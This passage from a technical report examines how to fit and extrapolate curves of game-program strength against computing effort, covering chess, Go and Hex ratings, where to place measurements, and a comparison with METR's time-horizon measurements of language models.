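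Fitting a curve to the logarithm of an Elo rating has a more basic problem: the result depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. With the published exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power raises a rating by about 12%. A player rated 2000 would gain 244 points, but the same player would gain 366 if the list's keepers had set the rating at 3000 (own arithmetic). For the three Stockfish 8 ratings, this form predicts about 5,000 points after twelve doublings, which is even worse than the straight line.

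Two series that both rise over time can appear more closely related than they are. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues compared changes from one program to the next. In Go, the slope remained similar, at 209 ± 37 points per tenfold increase. In chess, it fell to 93 ± 55, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. They note that this is a demanding test because programmers need time to make full use of new hardware. The chess result also deserves little weight because its typical error of 1,767 points is implausibly large for changes between successive programs.

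The published slopes are easier to compare as gains per doubling and as exponents. The conversions were done for this report, and they leave out the historical Go slope because it is mostly in ranks.

| Measurements | Elo points per doubling | Exponent of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, training (Jones) | 151 | 1.25 |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training (Neumann and Gros) | 66 | 0.55 |
| Oware, training (Neumann and Gros) | 45 | 0.37 |
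| Chess programs, 1957–2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | 73 | 0.61 |
| Stockfish 8, bottom four doublings of search | 225 | 1.87 |
| Stockfish 8, top four doublings of search | 24 | 0.20 |

The exponent of a power law in one game is weak evidence of the exponent in another. Hex and Connect Four both give a straight line, but a forecaster who applied Jones's Hex slope to Connect Four would overestimate the gain by a factor of more than two. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but they suggest that it may come from the games themselves or from Jones varying both the depth and the width of his networks.

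### Does a lead in computing power last?

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, examined what the choice of curve implies for competition between two developers whose computing power grows exponentially, one faster than the other. If the performance measure has an upper limit, the gap between their programs eventually shrinks to zero. If it has no limit and grows smoothly enough, the gap vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

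The curves fitted to Stockfish 8 lead to different outcomes if one developer doubles its computing power every year and another every two years. With the straight line, the faster developer's lead grows by 94 points a year indefinitely. With the curve that has a ceiling, the lead shrinks to zero. The slowing curve without a ceiling lies exactly on the boundary that Fogelson and colleagues found, and the lead settles at about 380 points (own arithmetic). Three weak-end ratings are consistent with both the curve that has a ceiling and the slowing curve without one, so they can't show whether a permanent lead is possible.

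The measure of strength matters as much as the curve. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points per doubling. Over five doublings, its win rate rises from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85%, 91% and 95%. On a plot of win rate, the program seems to be nearing its limit, although its Elo gain per doubling is constant and its Bradley–Terry strength rises by a larger amount each time. If a curve with a ceiling is fitted to these win rates, the ceiling reflects the scale's 100% maximum and need not be a limit on the program.

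In principle, strength in a finite game has an upper limit, because nobody can improve on perfect play. In 9×9 Hex, a random player is only about 2,000 points below that limit, and Jones's best networks reached it. Fogelson and colleagues treat Bradley–Terry strength as potentially unlimited in games without draws, provided nobody knows the best strategy. That may be a useful approximation for Go over the range of existing programs.

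A forecaster whose only concern is whether programs can beat a human champion needs a curve that is accurate up to champion level, and can leave open whether it has a ceiling far above that. Fogelson and colleagues observe that even a cheap smartphone can now defeat the best chess players, so further gains by the leading programs make no practical difference against them.

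## Where along the rating range should measurements be taken?

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict a Go program's strength after fourteen doublings of computing effort, but can rate it at only five levels of effort. If all five lie within the first four doublings, the prediction has a standard error of about 76 Elo points. If they are spread over the first twelve, the error is about 19. Both figures assume that strength rises in a straight line. If it curves instead, predictions from the narrow range are much worse, and the measurements show little sign of the problem.

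### The error of an extended line

The two figures come from the usual formula for the error of a fitted line:

standard error = σ × √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

Here σ is the standard error of each rating, n is the number of ratings, and x₀ is the number of doublings at which the forecaster wants a prediction. The average position of the measured levels is x̄, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄, which measures how spread out they are.

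In the example, σ is 20 Elo points. Levels at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings have an average of 2 and an Sxx of 10, so the error at 14 doublings is 20 × √(0.2 + 144/10), or 76 points. Levels at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 doublings have an average of 6 and an Sxx of 90, so the error is 20 × √(0.2 + 64/90), or 19 points. To get the same precision from the narrow set, the forecaster would have to play sixteen times as many games at every level.

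The formula accounts only for chance in the match results, not for fitting the wrong kind of curve. When MoGo played itself on the 9×9 board, each doubling gained about ten points less than the one before. A line fitted to the first four doublings of such a curve would overshoot by about 710 points at fourteen doublings, while the formula would still give an error of 76 points.

The forecaster would not see the bend in the narrow measurements either, because the standard error on the change in gain from one doubling to the next is 11 points, as large as the change itself. Spreading the five levels over twelve doublings reduces that error to 1.2 points, so the forecaster would see the bend clearly (own arithmetic). The middle levels are needed because a line passes exactly through any two ratings, however sharply the true curve bends between them.

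### The best places to measure

Hoel and Levine (1964) worked out where to take measurements to extrapolate a polynomial, such as a straight line or a quadratic, with the least error. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1965) extended the result to some other families of curves in *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs*. Hoel (1966) found an easier way to calculate the points and the share of measurements each should get in *A Simple Solution for Optimal Chebyshev Regression Extrapolation*.

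For a polynomial of degree m, the best design has m + 1 levels. If the measurable range is rescaled to go from −1 to 1, the levels are at cos(kπ/m) for k from 0 to m. A line needs only the two ends of the range, and a quadratic needs the ends and the middle. A cubic needs the ends and two points between them, which are 0, 3, 9 and 12 over a range of twelve doublings.

The smallest possible error is σ/√N times the Chebyshev polynomial T(z), where N is the total number of measurements and z is the target's position on the rescaled range. T(z) is z for a line, 2z² − 1 for a quadratic and 4z³ − 3z for a cubic. The table gives this error for a prediction at fourteen doublings, assuming the same total effort as five ratings with an error of 20 points each (own arithmetic).

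| Assumed curve | Smallest error, measuring 0 to 4 doublings | Smallest error, measuring 0 to 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 54 | 12 |
| Quadratic | 635 | 23 |
| Cubic | about 7,600 | 49 |

Predictions from weak-end measurements can be fairly precise only if the forecaster assumes a straight line. If the curve may bend, even the best arrangement of those measurements leaves an error of hundreds of points.

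The best designs also put most of the effort near the target. For a line measured over twelve doublings, seven-eighths of the effort goes to the top level. For a quadratic, the top level gets 61%, the middle 30% and the bottom 9% (own arithmetic). But each design is best only if the assumed curve is right, and it has no extra levels to check the curve. Using five evenly spaced levels raises the error for a line from 12 points to 19, a small increase given that it makes a bend detectable.

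Dailey's ratings for MoGo on the 9×9 board provide real data for testing the forecasts. The rating to be forecast is 2959, for the version of MoGo fifteen doublings above the weakest. The table shows how far each forecast would have missed (own calculations).

| Levels measured (doublings) | Error of a straight line | Error of a quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | +1,688 | −3,454 |
| 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | +463 | −162 |
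| 6, 9, 12 | +168 | −40 |

Spreading the five measurements over a wider range reduced the line's error by almost three-quarters and the quadratic's by 95%. More surprisingly, three strong levels (bottom row) gave better forecasts than five levels from the whole range. MoGo's gain fell quickly at first and slowly later, so no single line or quadratic fits both parts. The weak levels therefore pulled the fitted curve away from the target.

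A forecaster who only wants a good prediction should therefore measure as close to the target as possible. Measurements at weak levels are useful for finding out how far off a forecast from the weak end would have been.

### Close matches and long ladders

The error σ of each rating depends on which players the forecaster pairs and how many games they play. A match of 1,000 games measures an Elo lead with a standard error of about 11 points if the players are evenly matched, 25 if one scores 95%, and 55 if one scores 99%. To reduce the error to 11 points, the forecaster would need about 5,300 games at 95% and 25,000 at 99% (own arithmetic).

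Dailey's test against GNU Go shows the effect. In the results McIntyre forwarded, MoGo won 95% of 500 games with 65,536 playouts and 94% of 259 games with twice as many. The version with more playouts therefore came out 35 points weaker, but the difference has a standard error of about 58 points (own arithmetic), so that version could easily be somewhat stronger.

In a ladder, each version plays opponents close to its own strength. A version two levels down can also be a sensible opponent, because weaker versions move faster. If each level adds 80 to 100 points and doubles the thinking time, an hour of games between levels two apart is about as informative as an hour between neighbours (own arithmetic). Playing both kinds of match also helps check the measured steps. If two successive steps of 100 points each are correct, the top version should score 76% against the version two levels down.

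Errors accumulate along a ladder. If each of ten steps has an independent error of 11 points, the distance from bottom to top has an error of 11 × √10, or about 35 points. Playing more games reduces this error, but not one that is in the same direction at every step. If self-play exaggerates each step by 10 points, the ladder is 100 points too long after ten steps, however many games the forecaster plays.

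The remedy is an anchor, an outside opponent whose rating does not depend on the ladder. One anchor fixes the ladder's position on the rating scale, and a second, rated far above the first, checks the rating difference between the ladder's bottom and top. Dailey reached a similar conclusion when MoGo's ratings against GNU Go disagreed with those in his full study. He suggested playing a few thousand games between MoGo and a well-rated GNU Go, then using MoGo as a second anchor.

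A ladder made of different programs is harder to build. *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines* (xela, 2018) rated about 50 Go programs and configurations on a home computer, with GNU Go fixed at 1500 as the only anchor. After 1,310 games at five minutes per player, an average of about 52 each (own arithmetic), many ratings had 95% intervals of ±100 points or more.

Ratings at the top and bottom of the list were the least stable. The rating of one version of the program Oakfoam fell from 1437 to 1068 in a week, as its game count rose from 10 to 26. The rating software placed some estimates outside their 95% intervals, which xela attributed to a lack of data about programs near the top and bottom. The problem at the top disappeared after more games between versions of the program Ray with different neural networks.

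xela also looked for a program of low dan strength to fill the gap between Pachi with and without a neural network. The candidate, DreamGo, turned out to be nearly 800 points stronger than the better Pachi. An experimenter with a single program has no such difficulty, because changing the number of playouts creates an opponent at almost any level in between.

### A protocol for Go

These results suggest the following experiment:

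1. Take one version of one program and keep the board at 19×19. Use the same komi, machine and settings throughout, and change only the number of playouts per move.
2. Rate the program at thirteen levels, each with twice the playouts of the one below, from beginner strength to the strongest level the budget allows.
3. Play 1,000 games between neighbouring levels and several hundred between levels two apart. Start from many different balanced openings, so that the games are not near copies of one another.
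4. At every third level, add matches against at least two programs that choose their moves in other ways. Set their strength so that neither side scores above about 80%.
5. At three or more widely separated levels, let the program play rated people on a Go server.
6. Fit the curves to the lower nine levels and publish the forecast before playing any games at the top four.

It is hard to find one program that covers the whole rating range. A modern program's neural network already plays well without any search, so reducing the playouts probably won't weaken it to beginner level. An older Monte Carlo program without a network can play at beginner level, but it won't reach professional level.

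The alternative is to save versions of a neural network during training, as Jones did in Hex, and give each the same search. These versions can range from random play to superhuman strength, but "effort" then refers to training. An experimenter should not join the two kinds of series into one curve, because that would mix the effect of effort with that of better Go knowledge.

Games against people are slow to collect, but the experiment does not need many. With 100 fairly even games at each of two levels, the measured rating difference between the levels has a standard error of about 49 Elo points, or 5% of the difference if the levels are 1,000 points apart (own arithmetic). A discrepancy as large as the one between Dailey's two tests of MoGo would be obvious. However, the people's ratings must be reliable, and the experimenter has to convert their ranks to Elo points.

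The strongest levels take the most computing time. When neighbouring levels play each other, the match between the top two takes half of the total (own arithmetic). Playing fewer games at the strongest levels would be a mistake, because those results test the forecast.

Suppose the experimenter tests a line fitted to ratings at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 doublings, each with an error of 20 points. The forecast for twelve doublings has an error of 27 points, and the measured rating adds another 20, for a combined error of about 33. A miss of more than about 67 points would count against the line (own arithmetic). Ratings from a ladder share some of their errors, so the experimenter should simulate the whole set of matches many times and refit the curve each time, instead of relying on this calculation.

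It matters that the held-back levels are the strongest. Leaving out a middle level tests whether the curve can fill a gap between measurements, which is much easier than predicting what lies beyond them.

### Language models and long tasks

METR, a research nonprofit, has run into the same shortage of strong-end measurements in its work on language models. It rates a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

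As models improve, METR needs longer tasks to measure them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon.

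METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, so the tasks are weaker evidence than 31 timed ones would be. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the enlarged collection nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

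In March, METR (2026) examined how much its results depended on the analysis. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon of any model and so was closest to the end of the measurable range. No task was longer than 30 hours.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
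| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, weak-end data distorts a strong-end estimate. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate as task length increases. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve fall more slowly and cross 50% at a longer task length. Replacing those failures with successes shortens the estimated horizon by a quarter, even though it improves the model's record.

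The other two rows depend on the long tasks. Most of the drop from leaving out public tasks comes from a handful on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. The adjustment for errors is uncertain because it is also an extrapolation. METR added extra errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend back to zero errors. It could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. METR considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices of method, often a factor of two in either direction.

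### Where the comparison with Elo fails

METR's formula closely resembles Elo's, with the logarithm of a model's horizon in place of the player's rating and the logarithm of a task's length in place of the opponent's. METR's figures imply that doubling a task's length makes it about 70 Elo points harder for Opus 4.6 (own arithmetic).

But Elo measures an opponent's strength from its results, whereas METR infers a task's difficulty from the time people need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks directly from the results of 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps in Go rank also differ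 in difficulty.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities without converting them to human time, the plot looked almost identical to METR's after rescaling. METR's trend may therefore measure something like an Elo rating better than it measures task length. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the nearly linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue for longer tasks.

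Their tests could not settle that point. They fitted the curves to some families of tasks and predicted the results for the families they had left out, and METR did much the same in March. Those left-out families came from the same collection, which has a limit of about 30 hours, so both tests checked predictions only within the measured range.

Repeated attempts also give less information than their number suggests. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected a model to succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks if attempts were independent, but the actual share was 83%. Running a model more often on the same few long tasks is therefore a poor substitute for adding more long tasks. METR can't add tasks as easily as Go researchers can create a suitable opponent by doubling the number of playouts, because someone has to write each task and skilled people have to spend days on it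 to establish its length.

An outside anchor is also difficult to find, because horizons differ widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon at a few hours, well below the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in March. The models and tasks differ, so the gap does not show that either figure is wrong. Even within OpenAI's research, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

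*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of measurements that METR published in November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A task that every model fails, like a match that one side loses 100–0, shows that the models are too weak but not by how much.

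Later that month, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the older results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons changed considerably, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Including people's failed attempts, for example, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts all the horizons by that factor and doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong.
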